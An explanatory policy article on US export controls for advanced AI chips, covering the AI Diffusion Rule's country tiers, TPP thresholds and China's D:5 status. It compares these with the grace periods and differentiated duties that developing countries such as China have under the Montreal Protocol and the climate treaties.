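# US chip export tiers and the idea of a treaty grace period for China

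## How do export controls and environmental treaties sort countries?

The United States restricts exports of its most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips, and how strictly it does so depends largely on the buyer's country. Close partners can buy with little paperwork, while China is in the most restricted group, along with Russia, Iran and North Korea. Environmental treaties instead group countries by level of development. China counts as a developing country under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and under later climate treaties. Its obligations under these treaties have started later or been lighter than those of Germany or Japan.

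Export controls and environmental treaties have mostly sorted countries independently of each other. A negotiated agreement on advanced AI would involve both systems if China asked for a grace period like the one it has under the ozone treaty. A grace period is a fixed time during which a party need not yet meet duties that already bind others. It is one kind of what lawyers call differentiated obligations, which are treaty duties that vary by group of countries in content, timing or support. Whether a grace period could work while the chip controls stayed in place depends a good deal on how each system operates.

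### Licences, exceptions and country groups

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes and administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. These rules cover "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. They apply to shipments out of the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another and transfers between parties within a foreign country. They also apply to many foreign-made goods that contain American technology or derive from it, so a chip designed by Nvidia in California and made in Taiwan can fall under US rules even if it never enters the United States.

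An exporter starts by finding the item on the Commerce Control List. Advanced AI chips fall under entry 3A090, and computers that contain them fall under 4A090. Each entry lists the reasons for control, such as national security or missile technology, and the exporter checks whether a licence, which is BIS's permission for a particular transaction, is required for those reasons at the destination. If it is, the exporter may be able to use a licence exception, a standing permission that lets anyone who meets its conditions ship without applying. If no exception fits, the exporter applies for a licence and waits for BIS's decision.

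US export controls rely heavily on country groups, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists in *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*. Group A covers members of four non-proliferation regimes, including the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and has two further columns, A:5 and A:6, for trusted destinations. Group B includes most of the world. Group D has a column for each of five concerns: national security, nuclear, chemical and biological, missile technology, and arms embargo. Group E is for state supporters of terrorism and countries under a unilateral embargo. The groups overlap, and Israel appears in A, B and D. China is in neither A nor B and is listed in four of the five D columns. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have added a simpler three-tier ranking for AI chips on top of these groups, but BIS never enforced it and formally rescinded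 it in November 2026.

The United Arab Emirates' (UAE) recent move between groups shows how they affect exports. Until July 2026 the UAE was in Group B, which made it eligible for some licence exceptions. It was also in D:3 and D:4, the chemical and missile columns, which ruled out others. For instance, an American company could not use the exception for temporary exports to take a missile-controlled drone to a trade show in the UAE. BIS removed the country from both D columns and added it to A:5 in the Federal Register notice *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates Under the Export Administration* (2026). The UAE government and companies that BIS approves can now use a broad exception called Strategic Trade Authorization, and they can receive advanced AI chips without a licence if BIS has approved them for chips. Every other buyer in the UAE still needs a licence for those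 chips. The 2018 act exempts BIS from the usual comment period and delay, so the change took effect on 10 July 2026, the day the notice first went on public inspection.

For AI chips, the groups also determine where BIS enforces the licence requirement. In July 2026 the requirement applied worldwide, but according to the same Federal Register notice, BIS enforced it only for destinations in D:1, D:4 and D:5 that were not also in A:5 or A:6, and for companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau, wherever they operated. (The UAE's unapproved buyers were a special case, and in November BIS added five more countries.) A company based in a D:5 country is therefore still covered when it opens a data centre abroad.

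### How a country enters Country Group D:5

Column D:5 lists the countries under a US arms embargo. The State Department, not BIS, chooses them in section 126.1 of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, a separate set of rules for weapons. If the two lists differ, the State Department's prevails.

Under the rules reproduced by FindLaw (2025), a country can be listed because the UN Security Council has imposed sanctions, because the Secretary of State has found that its government supports terrorism or does not cooperate fully against it, or because of an embargo under a US statute such as the International Religious Freedom Act or the Child Soldiers Prevention Act. A catch-all also covers exports that would not further "world peace and the security and foreign policy of the United States", which gives the State Department broad discretion. None of the grounds mentions income or stage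 of development.

The State Department suspended arms exports to China in June 1989, within days of the killings around Tiananmen Square, and added the country to section 126.1 in 1993. The Code of Federal Regulations (2022) lists China in the shorter and harsher of two tables, where the policy is denial. The other table lists countries for which the regulations specify qualifications. China's place in the group that now determines its access to AI chips therefore began as a response to a massacre. Successive administrations have kept it there for their own reasons, but the chip rules still rely on a list that the State Department keeps to control arms exports.

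A country can leave D:5, the arms embargo column. The White House announced on 26 October 2025 that it had lifted the arms embargo on Cambodia, and on 7 November the State Department removed Cambodia from section 126.1, citing its "diligent pursuit of peace and security" and its renewed cooperation on defence and transnational crime. That removal alone ended Cambodia's D:5 status, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained in *Conforming Change to the Export Administration Regulations for Cambodia* (2026), which deleted the leftover mark from the BIS table in February 2026. Cambodia stayed in D:1, the national security column, and BIS kept its restrictions on military end users there. The law firm Fenwick cautions in *Regulatory Impact of Arms Embargo Country Designations* (2026) that many transactions still need a licence after a country leaves the embargo list, though applications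 may be reviewed more favourably.

The US government makes a political decision about whether a country leaves D:5, and no waiting period or performance test entitles a country to removal.

### Presumption of denial, and what case-by-case review changes

A licence application's prospects depend on BIS's review policy for the item and destination. Under a presumption of denial, officials start from refusal, and the applicant must give them a strong reason to approve. Under case-by-case review, officials weigh the particular transaction without presuming refusal, though they may still refuse.

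Until January 2026 every application to send advanced AI chips to China met a presumption of denial. BIS then moved one class of chips to case-by-case review, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The class takes in Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and weaker chips, and the exporter has to earn the better treatment:

- US customers must not wait longer for their own orders because of the sale, and the chips must not use up factory capacity that would otherwise make equal or better chips for them.
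- Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the company has shipped to customers for use in the United States.
- The Chinese recipient has to screen its own customers, so that barred parties do not get in remotely.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test each shipment, though it may do so by sampling.

An application without the required certification still faces a presumption of denial. BIS expected the change to bring about 100 more applications a year, since companies are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default. That estimate suggests that much of the effect of a presumption of denial is on sales for which companies never seek a license.

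The change was also narrower than headlines suggested, covering only exports from the United States to end users in China and Macau. The presumption of denial still applies if a distributor in a third country re-exports the same H200 to the same Chinese customer, or if the Chinese company wants the chip for a subsidiary abroad.

### Total processing performance, with the H100 worked out

The January rule has two technical ceilings. One is for memory: total bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The other is for computing power, and here the EAR use a measure of their own, total processing performance (TPP). The formula is

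TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

where MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions, that the chip can perform in a second at its theoretical peak. The factor of 2 is there because chip makers count each such step as two operations. In their terms, then, TPP is simply trillions of operations per second times the length in bits of the numbers the chip is working on.

Take the Nvidia H100, the workhorse of AI training in 2023 and 2024. Its peak rate on 16-bit numbers is about 989 trillion operations per second, and 989 × 16 = 15,824. On 8-bit numbers the chip is twice as fast, about 1,979 trillion operations per second, but the multiplier halves, and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Either way the answer is about 15,800. This is why the bit length is in the formula: a manufacturer cannot change a chip's standing much by quoting its speed on shorter, easier numbers. (Nvidia also advertises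 figures twice as high that rely on skipping zeros in the data. Those do not count.)

The January ceiling requires a chip's total processing performance (TPP) to be below 21,000, a limit about a third higher than the H100's TPP. The H200 has more and faster memory than the H100 but the same processing power, so it falls under the ceiling.

BIS also adds up TPP across chips. Its November 2026 interim final rule on remote access requires a licence to send chips to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies from D:5 countries or Macau, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). At 15,824 TPP per H100, the threshold equals 758 H100s. Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) similarly gives about 750. For comparison, companies now train leading models on tens of thousands of such chips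 or more.

### Article 5 of the Montreal Protocol

The ozone treaty requires each country that has joined it to keep both its national production and its national consumption of each family of chemicals below a ceiling that falls over time, usually to zero. Consumption means production plus imports minus exports, with each chemical weighted by the damage it does to ozone. Article 5 sets out how these rules differ for developing countries, and the UN Environment Programme publishes the current text on its website as *Article 5*.

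To qualify under Article 5, a party had to be a developing country and consume less than 0.3 kilograms per head per year of the chemicals in Annex A, chiefly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then common in refrigerators and spray cans. It had to meet that test on the day the Protocol entered into force for it, or at some later time before 1999. Because the threshold is per head, a country of 1.2 billion people, roughly China's population in the mid-1990s, could consume just under 360,000 weighted tonnes a year and still qualify. Article 5 has no income ceiling and no provision for removing a country as it grows richer.

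A qualifying country, or Article 5 party, may delay compliance with the main control measures by ten years "in order to meet its basic domestic needs". The 0.3-kilogram test and the ten-year delay both date from the 1987 wording, which is preserved in an older version of UNEP's *Article 5*. During the delay, a country had to keep its consumption of Annex A chemicals at or below 0.3 kilograms per head and its consumption of Annex B chemicals at or below 0.2. The cuts that followed were measured from the country's average consumption in 1995 to 1997 or from 0.3 kilograms per head, whichever was lower, so a country that built up its CFC industry during the grace period could not count all of that growth in its baseline.

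The ten-year gap for CFCs later grew to fourteen years. Article 5 ties the delay to the timetable that the parties agreed in London in 1990, which required rich countries to give up CFCs by 2000 and so gave developing countries until 2010. In 1992 the rich countries brought their own deadline forward to 1996, but the developing countries' deadline stayed at 2010.

For chemicals controlled later, the parties gave developing countries a separate schedule of gradual cuts. The clearest example is hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), the first substitutes for CFCs. Article 5 parties had to freeze HCFCs in 2013 at the average level for 2009 and 2010, then cut them to 90 per cent of that level in 2015, 65 per cent in 2020 and 32.5 per cent in 2025. The limit falls to zero in 2030, with a small allowance until 2040 for servicing old equipment and a few special uses. A country on such a schedule has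 duties for almost the whole period, but at any given date they are looser than those of developed countries.

### Money, technology and the right to complain

The bargain offered Article 5 countries money and technology as well as time. The London meeting agreed on the Multilateral Fund, under Article 10, which pays these countries' agreed incremental costs of compliance, such as the extra expense of converting a refrigerator factory away from CFCs. The other parties contribute broadly in proportion to their UN dues, and each side has seven members on the fund's executive committee. Article 10A requires every party to take "every practicable step" to ensure that the best available substitutes and related technology reach Article 5 parties quickly and on fair and most favourable terms.

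Paragraphs 5 to 7 of Article 5 tie these promises to the duties. Under paragraph 5, developing countries' capacity to comply, and their actual compliance, "will depend upon the effective implementation" of the financial cooperation in Article 10 and the technology transfer in Article 10A. This paragraph alone does not release any country from its obligations. Under paragraph 6, an Article 5 party that has taken all practicable steps and still cannot meet an obligation, because money or technology did not arrive as promised, may notify the treaty's secretariat in writing. The secretariat passes the notice to all parties, who decide on "appropriate action" at their next meeting, giving due recognition to paragraph 5. Under paragraph 7, no one may start the treaty's non-compliance procedure against the notifying country in the meantime, and the meeting can extend that protection.

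The automatic part is a pause until the next meeting of the parties, normally a year at most. Anything beyond that needs a decision. If consensus fails, a decision takes two-thirds of the votes, including a majority of Article 5 parties and a majority of the rest, so each side has a veto. A developing country therefore cannot excuse itself by declaring the technology late, but the donors cannot treat its failure as ordinary non-compliance until a meeting has considered whether they kept their own side of the deal.

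Under paragraph 4 of Article 5 of the Montreal Protocol, a party that cannot obtain an adequate supply of the controlled chemicals during its grace period may notify the secretariat, and the parties must consider the matter at their next meeting. The drafters saw that a grace period would be of little use to a country that could not buy the chemicals.

### The Kigali timetables

In 2016, in Kigali, the parties extended the Protocol to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which had replaced the earlier chemicals in air conditioners and refrigerators. HFCs do not harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. The Kigali Amendment reduces their use without eliminating it, and this time the parties split the developing countries into two groups. The first includes China and most of the developing world. The second is India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and the Arab states of the Gulf, several of which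 argued that substitutes were harder to use in their hot climates. The percentages are the share of its baseline that a country may still consume.

| | Most developed countries | Developing countries, first group (includes China) | Developing countries, second group (includes India) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline years for HFCs | 2011–2013 | 2020–2022 | 2024–2026 |
| Share of HCFC baseline added | 15% | 65% | 65% |
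| First stage | 2019–2023: 90% | 2024–2028: 100% | 2028–2031: 100% |
| Second stage | 2024–2028: 60% | 2029–2034: 90% | 2032–2036: 90% |
| Third stage | 2029–2033: 30% | 2035–2039: 70% | 2037–2041: 80% |
| Fourth stage | 2034–2035: 20% | 2040–2044: 50% | 2042–2046: 70% |
| Final stage | from 2036: 15% | from 2045: 20% | from 2047: 15% |

UNEP's current text of Article 5 sets out the two schedules for developing countries, and the UK government's *Kigali Amendment* (2024) gives the start date and baseline for developed countries.

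The top two rows matter almost as much as the dates. A later baseline lets a growing industry count its recent, higher output, and the added share of HCFCs leaves room for factories that have yet to switch. China therefore gets both a later start and a higher baseline. But its freeze on HFCs has applied since 2024, so its grace period, in the strict sense of a time without a ceiling, is already over.

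### The climate treaties

The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) of 1992 sorts countries by name rather than by a threshold like the ozone treaty's 0.3 kilograms. Annex I lists the industrialised countries, meaning those that were then members of the OECD (the association of rich market economies), plus Russia and other former communist states in Europe. Most of the OECD members are also listed in Annex II and must provide finance and help with technology. China is in neither annex. Much like the ozone treaty, Article 4(7) of the Convention says that how far developing countries carry out their commitments will depend on whether developed countries deliver money and technology. The Convention has no counterpart to the notification procedure in Article 5(6) of the ozone treaty.

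The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emission targets for Annex I countries but none for China. Unlike a grace period, China's exemption had no end date. In July 1997, before the protocol was adopted, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that bound the United States without also setting scheduled commitments for developing countries in the same period. The United States never ratified Kyoto.

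The Paris Agreement of 2015 dropped the annexes. It still refers to "developed" and "developing" countries but doesn't list which are which. Every party sets its own target in a "nationally determined contribution" and submits a new one every five years. Developed countries should lead with absolute, economy-wide cuts and must provide finance. Developing countries should move towards such cuts over time, and those that need it get some flexibility in how they report. China takes part as a developing country and chose its own targets. It first promised that its carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030. In September 2025 it announced its first absolute target, to cut net greenhouse gas emissions to 7 to 10 per cent below their peak by 2035.

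China's privilege has therefore narrowed from one treaty to the next. It had no target under Kyoto, and now it has one that it sets itself. But it has kept its developing-country status in each treaty, and its deadlines under the ozone treaty are still later than those of developed countries.

Environmental treaties give poorer countries, including China, more time before they must limit something they already make or use. US export controls keep advanced chips from countries that Washington distrusts, China among them, for as long as the distrust lasts. Under an AI agreement with a grace period, China would be free for some years to build what others had agreed to limit, but unable to buy the best chips to build it with. Would that grace period be worth anything to China, and would the United States ever have reason to grant it?

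## What did the AI Diffusion Rule do, and where did it place China?

The AI Diffusion Rule changed much less for China than for most other countries. Chinese buyers already faced a presumption of denial for the best American AI chips, and the rule would have kept it in place. It would have newly required data centres in countries such as Brazil, Poland and India to get US permission for large orders. BIS issued the rule in the last week of Joe Biden's presidency and gave exporters until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before that deadline, under Donald Trump, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would formally rescind it later.

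### The controls of 2022 and 2023

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to require a licence for sending advanced AI chips, or computers containing them, to China. It also restricted the machines that Chinese companies would need to make such chips themselves. BIS restates its reasons in the full text of the diffusion rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It expected China's armed forces and intelligence services to use advanced AI for faster planning and logistics, for autonomous weapons, and for designing and testing weapons, including nuclear ones. It also expected the Chinese state to use AI to watch its citizens.

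The 2022 limits depended partly on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia slowed that link and kept selling China modified chips, the A800 and H800, which were otherwise very capable. BIS rewrote the limits in October 2023. Since then, entry 3A090.a of the control list has covered any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, which is less than a third of an H100's. It also covers data-centre chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if their "performance density" is at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, counting only the parts made with modern, non-flat transistors. Without the density test, a manufacturer could have avoided the limit by splitting one powerful processor into several small ones, each under 4,800.

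In 2023 BIS also extended the controls from China to the other countries in columns D:1, D:4 and D:5, and to the foreign subsidiaries of companies from D:5 or Macau. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI chips need, and more kinds of chip-making equipment. China was therefore the original target of these controls and had been under them for more than two years by the time of the diffusion rule.

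### Why extend licensing to the whole world?

Earlier controls were meant to keep even small numbers of chips away from particular buyers. In January 2025, BIS addressed large numbers of chips going to buyers it had no particular concerns about. Training the most advanced models takes thousands of chips working together for months, so a government that controls where big clusters are built has some control over where those models are trained.

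Diversion was the most immediate worry. BIS cited public reporting that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy restricted chips. Those purchases were already illegal without a licence under the 2023 rule. But when a shipment to an ordinary Malaysian company needs no licence, BIS does not see it and cannot ask who is behind the company. With a worldwide licence requirement, officials could have seen where the chips went and how buyers planned to use them, and could have attached conditions.

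BIS also worried that finished models could be stolen. A model's "weights" are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can usually use the model without repeating the training. Weights fit on ordinary storage devices. BIS reasoned that a single theft could be irreversible because the thief could share unlimited copies, and that some risk remained even in an allied country with good export controls.

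BIS still wanted the trade to continue. It wrote that foreign companies would find uses for AI that American ones would miss, and that American developers might need to build clusters and store models abroad. The 2018 export control act also requires BIS to weigh how its controls affect US technological leadership, which sales help fund. As a compromise, the rule let the technology spread in stages. Less trusted countries would get large clusters and advanced weights later than the United States and its close allies, giving officials time to learn what each generation of models could do before it spread further.

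### Three groups, and the word "tier"

Almost everyone called the rule's country groups Tier 1, Tier 2 and Tier 3, but BIS did not use those names in its explanation or in the licensing provisions. It referred instead to destinations in "paragraph (a)" of a new supplement, to Country Group D:5 and Macau, and to all other destinations. The popular names suggest a ranking, which fairly describes the rule's effect.

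| Usual name | Members | BIS's stated grounds | Large orders of advanced chips | Closed model weights above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | The United States and 18 named partners | Measures against diversion, and an economy where firms will use AI for shared security interests | No licence, once the buyer has certified its compliance | No licence, if storage meets security standards |
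| Tier 2 | Everywhere not in the other two groups | None of its own | Presumption of approval up to a national cap, then denial | Presumption of denial, with an exception for firms based in Tier 1 |
| Tier 3 | Macau and Country Group D:5, including China | "Countries of concern" | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists the 18 partners in *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025) as Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. The stated criteria required both that a country's government had acted to prevent diversion and that the country had an "ecosystem" that would encourage firms to use advanced AI in the common interest of the United States and its allies. The second condition is vague, and BIS published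 no findings applying it to individual countries.

The tier assignments are hard to reconstruct from the tests alone. Ten members of the European Union were in Tier 1 and seventeen were in Tier 2. Nineteen of NATO's 32 members were also in Tier 2, among them Poland, Portugal and the Baltic states. India and Poland were left out of Tier 1 even though both belong to A:5, the column that BIS already used for trusted destinations. Taiwan, which is in the less favoured A:6, was in Tier 1. It makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so leaving it out would have been awkward, but BIS did not give this as a reason.

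For Tier 3, BIS used the existing D:5 list of arms-embargoed countries and added Macau, so China was still classified on the basis of the arms embargo. BIS wrote that it was making "no changes to the strict rules" for that group.

### How a Tier 1 company bought chips

The rule required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, but an exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization removed that requirement for most buyers in the 18 partner countries that made up Tier 1. To qualify, a buyer had to be located in a Tier 1 country and also have its headquarters, and its ultimate parent's headquarters, in one. The German subsidiary of a Chinese or Polish company did not qualify, because its parent was headquartered outside Tier 1.

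The buyer signed one certificate covering all future shipments. In it, the buyer promised not to pass the chips to anyone based outside Tier 1 without BIS's permission, and not to rent them to a customer from outside Tier 1 for training a controlled model. The seller had to send the certificate to BIS only if the total TPP of the chips the buyer was receiving reached 253 million, about 16,000 H100s. A medium-sized company in Munich or Osaka only had to fill out a form and keep some records.

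### The cap for everyone else: 790 million TPP

BIS would presume approval of ordinary licence applications for chip exports to a Tier 2 country until the chips' combined TPP reached 790 million. Beyond that, its policy was to deny them. The limit applied to the running total across 2025 to 2027, not to each year separately. Chips delivered before 2025 did not count, and chips that broke or left the country stopped counting.

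An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so the national cap works out as

790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 49,900

or about 50,000 H100s. Newer chips would have used up the allowance faster, because the cap measured computing power and not the number of units. A chip with twice the TPP cost twice as much of it.

Every Tier 2 country had the same cap, so India, with some 1.45 billion people, and Estonia, with fewer than 1.4 million, could each license about 50,000 H100s by the end of 2027. That is one for every 29,000 people in India and one for every 27 in Estonia. BIS was concerned with how large a cluster could be assembled outside the allied countries, not with distributing chips in proportion to population, and a cluster of 50,000 chips can train the same model in either country. BIS also wanted the cap to constrain companies, writing that the limits would encourage them to apply for the special status described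 below, which brought larger allowances along with security inspections.

The rule gave China no allowance. An application to send even one H100 to China for a data centre faced a presumption of denial. So did an application on behalf of a Chinese company in any Tier 2 country, even if that country had used none of its allowance of 790 million.

Two administrative details made the cap harder to game. An applicant had to attach a purchase order for the actual quantity, so a distributor could not reserve part of a country's allowance on speculation. A licence for these chips also generally ran for one year, while most BIS licences run for four. BIS planned to publish a running total for each country. Companies in the larger markets would still have raced to claim their country's allowance, since BIS set no method for dividing it among competing applicants.

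### More for governments that gave assurances

If a Tier 2 government promised the United States that it would protect the chips in line with American security interests, BIS could raise its cap by up to 100 per cent, to as many as 1.58 billion TPP, or about 100,000 H100s. The rule listed no conditions that would guarantee the increase, so the decision remained with Washington.

On 24 January 2025, four days after a new administration took office, the list of governments that had given such assurances was still empty. No country ever received the higher cap. The rule made no equivalent offer to China, since a Tier 3 government could not improve its position by promising anything.

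### Small orders without a licence

BIS created an exception called Low Processing Performance for universities, hospitals and ordinary businesses, which buy too few AI chips to train a leading model. Each buyer outside Tier 3 could receive up to 26.9 million TPP (1,700 H100s) per calendar year without a licence. These orders did not count towards a country's cap, because BIS counted only licensed chips.

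The chips had to come straight from the exporter, not through a distributor. The buyer had to certify that its combined purchases from all suppliers had not exceeded the annual limit, and BIS counted companies with the same ultimate parent as one buyer. Companies with a parent in China were excluded wherever they were located.

This was the weakest part of the rule. Thirty unconnected buyers, each taking its full 1,700 chips, would have received more in one year than the national cap allowed in three. BIS would have had only the buyers' signed certificates and the exporters' notices to identify any shell companies among them. Exporters had to notify BIS before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP, about 200 H100s, so a large diversion would at least have left a record.

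### The approved data-centre operators

The largest volumes would have gone through companies that BIS approved in advance, known as validated end users. BIS had opened this programme to data centres in October 2024, and the diffusion rule divided it into two kinds of approval.

A "universal" validated end user had to come from a Tier 1 country. One approval let it build data centres anywhere outside Tier 3, provided it kept no more than 25 per cent of its computing power outside Tier 1 and no more than 7 per cent in any one Tier 2 country. An American company also had to keep at least half of its total in the United States. If Microsoft had a million H100s, for example, it would have to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It could place at most 250,000 in Tier 2 countries, with at most 70,000 in any one of them, which is still more than a whole country's ordinary cap.

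A "national" validated end user could be based in any country outside Tier 3, but it needed separate approval for each country where it operated. In each country, it had its own allowance, which grew every quarter until the start of 2027.

| Period | Limit per company per country, in TPP | In H100s |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 1,582,500,000 | 100,000 |
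| Second quarter of 2026 | 2,690,250,000 | 170,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | 4,272,750,000 | 270,000 |
| All of 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

The TPP figures convert to almost exactly round numbers of H100s, so BIS probably chose the number of chips first and then converted it to TPP. It aimed to keep these operators about twelve months, or one generation, behind the cluster size it thought the most advanced models would need. This is the part of the rule most like a treaty timetable, and it did not apply to China.

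Neither kind of operator drew on the national cap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains this with an imaginary company, ABC. Before BIS approves ABC, each licensed chip it receives uses up some of the host country's 790 million TPP. After approval, new chips count against ABC's own allowance instead. Several approved companies could operate in the same country, each with up to 320,000 H100s by 2027. Reports that the rule limited a country such as India to 50,000 chips were therefore wrong unless they added that the limit applied only to companies without approval.

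To be approved, applicants had to meet the US government's security standard for sensitive cloud services and use server rooms without windows. Guards had to patrol at all hours unless the site had an intrusion alarm with a fifteen-minute response time. A national operator also had to show how it could verify that chips were still in the right country, for instance by measuring how long signals took to reach nearby secure servers.

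Many of the conditions concerned China and the rest of Tier 3. An operator could have no ties to these countries' military or intelligence services, including through joint research. It had to show that it no longer depended on Tier 3 suppliers for advanced chips or networking equipment, and report almost any shareholding from those countries. People who had worked for a Tier 3 government could not enter the data centre unescorted. A company in the Gulf or South-East Asia with Huawei equipment in its server halls would have had to choose between that equipment and a large supply of Nvidia chips. The rule limited China's position in third countries more through these conditions than through its changes to direct sales.

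### Model weights trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations

The rule imposed BIS's first controls on the weights of AI models. It added a new entry to the control list, 4E091, covering unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. BIS used training computation as a stand-in for a model's capabilities, but admitted that someone might find a better measure.

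An H100 performs at most about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and large training runs might achieve 40 per cent of that. At that rate, 50,000 H100s would need about 58 days to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and a company with 1,700 would need almost five years. The small-order limit therefore kept a single buyer well away from the threshold, but the national cap still allowed a country to reach it by putting all its chips in one cluster. BIS expected the frontier to be well past 10<sup>26</sup> by 2027 and relied on that growth to leave such a cluster behind.

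BIS applied a presumption of denial to applications to send controlled weights to end users based outside Tier 1, so on this point an Indian company was hardly better off than a Chinese one. A company from Tier 1 could hold the weights in a Tier 2 country without a licence if the facility met the security standards, but it could not do so in China. Approved data-centre operators needed BIS's permission to train a controlled model outside Tier 1, though they could fine-tune one within limits.

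The control also covered model weights produced abroad. If a French developer trained a model above the threshold on American-designed chips, the weights fell under US rules even if no American had worked on the model. This extended the "foreign direct product" principle, under which BIS already controlled chips made abroad with American technology.

Three exclusions narrowed the control considerably:

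- Published weights were free. BIS knew of no open model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in January 2025, and it judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being.
- A closed model escaped the control if it was less capable than the best open one, since a hostile buyer could simply download the latter. The threshold would thus have risen whenever a better open model appeared.
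- Using a model over the internet required no new permission. A customer in a Tier 2 country could send questions to a model in Virginia and receive the answers as before.

The first two exclusions mattered particularly to China. Chinese developers could download any open model from abroad, and they could have relaxed an American export control by releasing a strong open model of their own.

### What was left for China

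The diffusion rule kept open the trade that the strict rules already allowed. Chips not made for data centres, such as powerful gaming cards, and a weaker class of data-centre chips could go to China under an exception called Notified Advanced Computing. The exporter had to notify BIS at least 25 days before shipping, and officials then checked the buyer. The new rule required more information from exporters, including the chip's memory bandwidth and whether the buyer would put it into a cluster. BIS expected this to speed up reviews and raise the share of notices that passed the initial review. The rule therefore changed China's treatment slightly, and may have made weaker chips easier to sell there.

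The rule's other routes were closed to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security barred both kinds of data-centre approval in Macau and D:5 countries, including China, which also could not use the small-order exception. An older "general" version of the validated end-user programme named China and India as its two eligible countries, but it covered other goods.

### How companies and governments received it

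The administration defended the rule mainly with two arguments, one about smuggling and one about where the next data centres would be built. The smuggling argument was the one in the rule itself. Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, made the second to reporters, saying that the United States should not let the infrastructure for advanced AI move abroad as the chip and battery industries had, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars to bring them back. Gulf states were offering cheap energy and ample capital, and American companies deciding purely on price might well have built their largest clusters there. The requirement that such companies keep half of their computing power at home directly addressed this risk.

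Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also supported the rule in its April 2025 comments, but it asked BIS to lower the limit for small orders, because smugglers could exploit it, and to make it easier for Tier 2 countries with secure data centres to obtain more chips. The thirty-buyer calculation above gives some support to the first request.

Nvidia objected on the day BIS announced the rule. Ned Finkle, its vice president for government affairs, called the rule misguided and complained that officials had drafted more than 200 pages in secret without proper legislative review. He argued that it would weaken American leadership by interfering with competition, and that it would control technology already found in gaming PCs. This last complaint is hard to reconcile with the rule's text. The most powerful gaming cards did exceed a TPP of 4,800 and so came under the worldwide requirement,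 but BIS had extended an exception for chips not made for data centres from some countries to all those outside Tier 3, so the cards needed no licence there.

Nvidia's argument about competition was stronger, and other companies shared it. In February 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, urged the Trump administration to drop the quantity limits for Tier 2, warning that countries unsure of their American supply would turn to China. They could have done so only if Chinese manufacturers had enough good chips left over to export. The rule never took effect, so there are no sales figures to test the claim. Still, a customer planning a data centre for ten years would have had reason to worry, because BIS published no caps beyond 2027 and said only that it would review them every year.

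Among Tier 2 governments, the Europeans complained most visibly. Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič of the European Commission said in a joint statement that they were concerned about the limits on some member states, and that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. They also had a practical grievance, because the EU is a single market but a German buyer that had signed the Tier 1 certificate could not have passed its chips to a company in Warsaw without permission from BIS. Poland's government objected to being placed below its western neighbours when it was one of the United States' closest military partners in Europe. Under the rule, Polish companies could seek approval as national operators and their government could offer assurances, but Germany had to do neither.

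China's Ministry of Commerce also responded on 13 January. It accused the Biden administration of stretching the idea of national security and abusing export controls, in violation of international trade rules, and said that China would take necessary measures to protect its interests. It further complained that Washington was interfering in other countries' trade with China. This objection fitted the new rule best, because China's own access to advanced chips was already closed, but a company in Malaysia or the Emirates would now have had to loosen its Chinese ties to get American chips in large numbers.

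## Which group is China in now that the rule is gone?

China is still in Country Group D:5, and BIS still presumes denial when an exporter asks to send it the best American AI chips. But BIS now treats China slightly differently from the rest of the group. Since January 2026 it has considered case by case any application to send one class of older chips to a buyer in China or Macau, while still presuming denial for the same chips if the buyer is in Russia or Iran. Ten months later BIS tightened other controls by requiring licences for foreign data centres that rent a lot of computing power to Chinese companies.

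### What went with the diffusion rule, and what stayed

On 13 May 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce in charge of BIS, told enforcement officials not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS said in its announcement that the rule would have burdened companies and harmed relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to "second-tier status". This objection concerned countries like Poland and India, not China. The earlier controls on China stayed in force, as did those on most of the Middle East and on Chinese-owned companies anywhere, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

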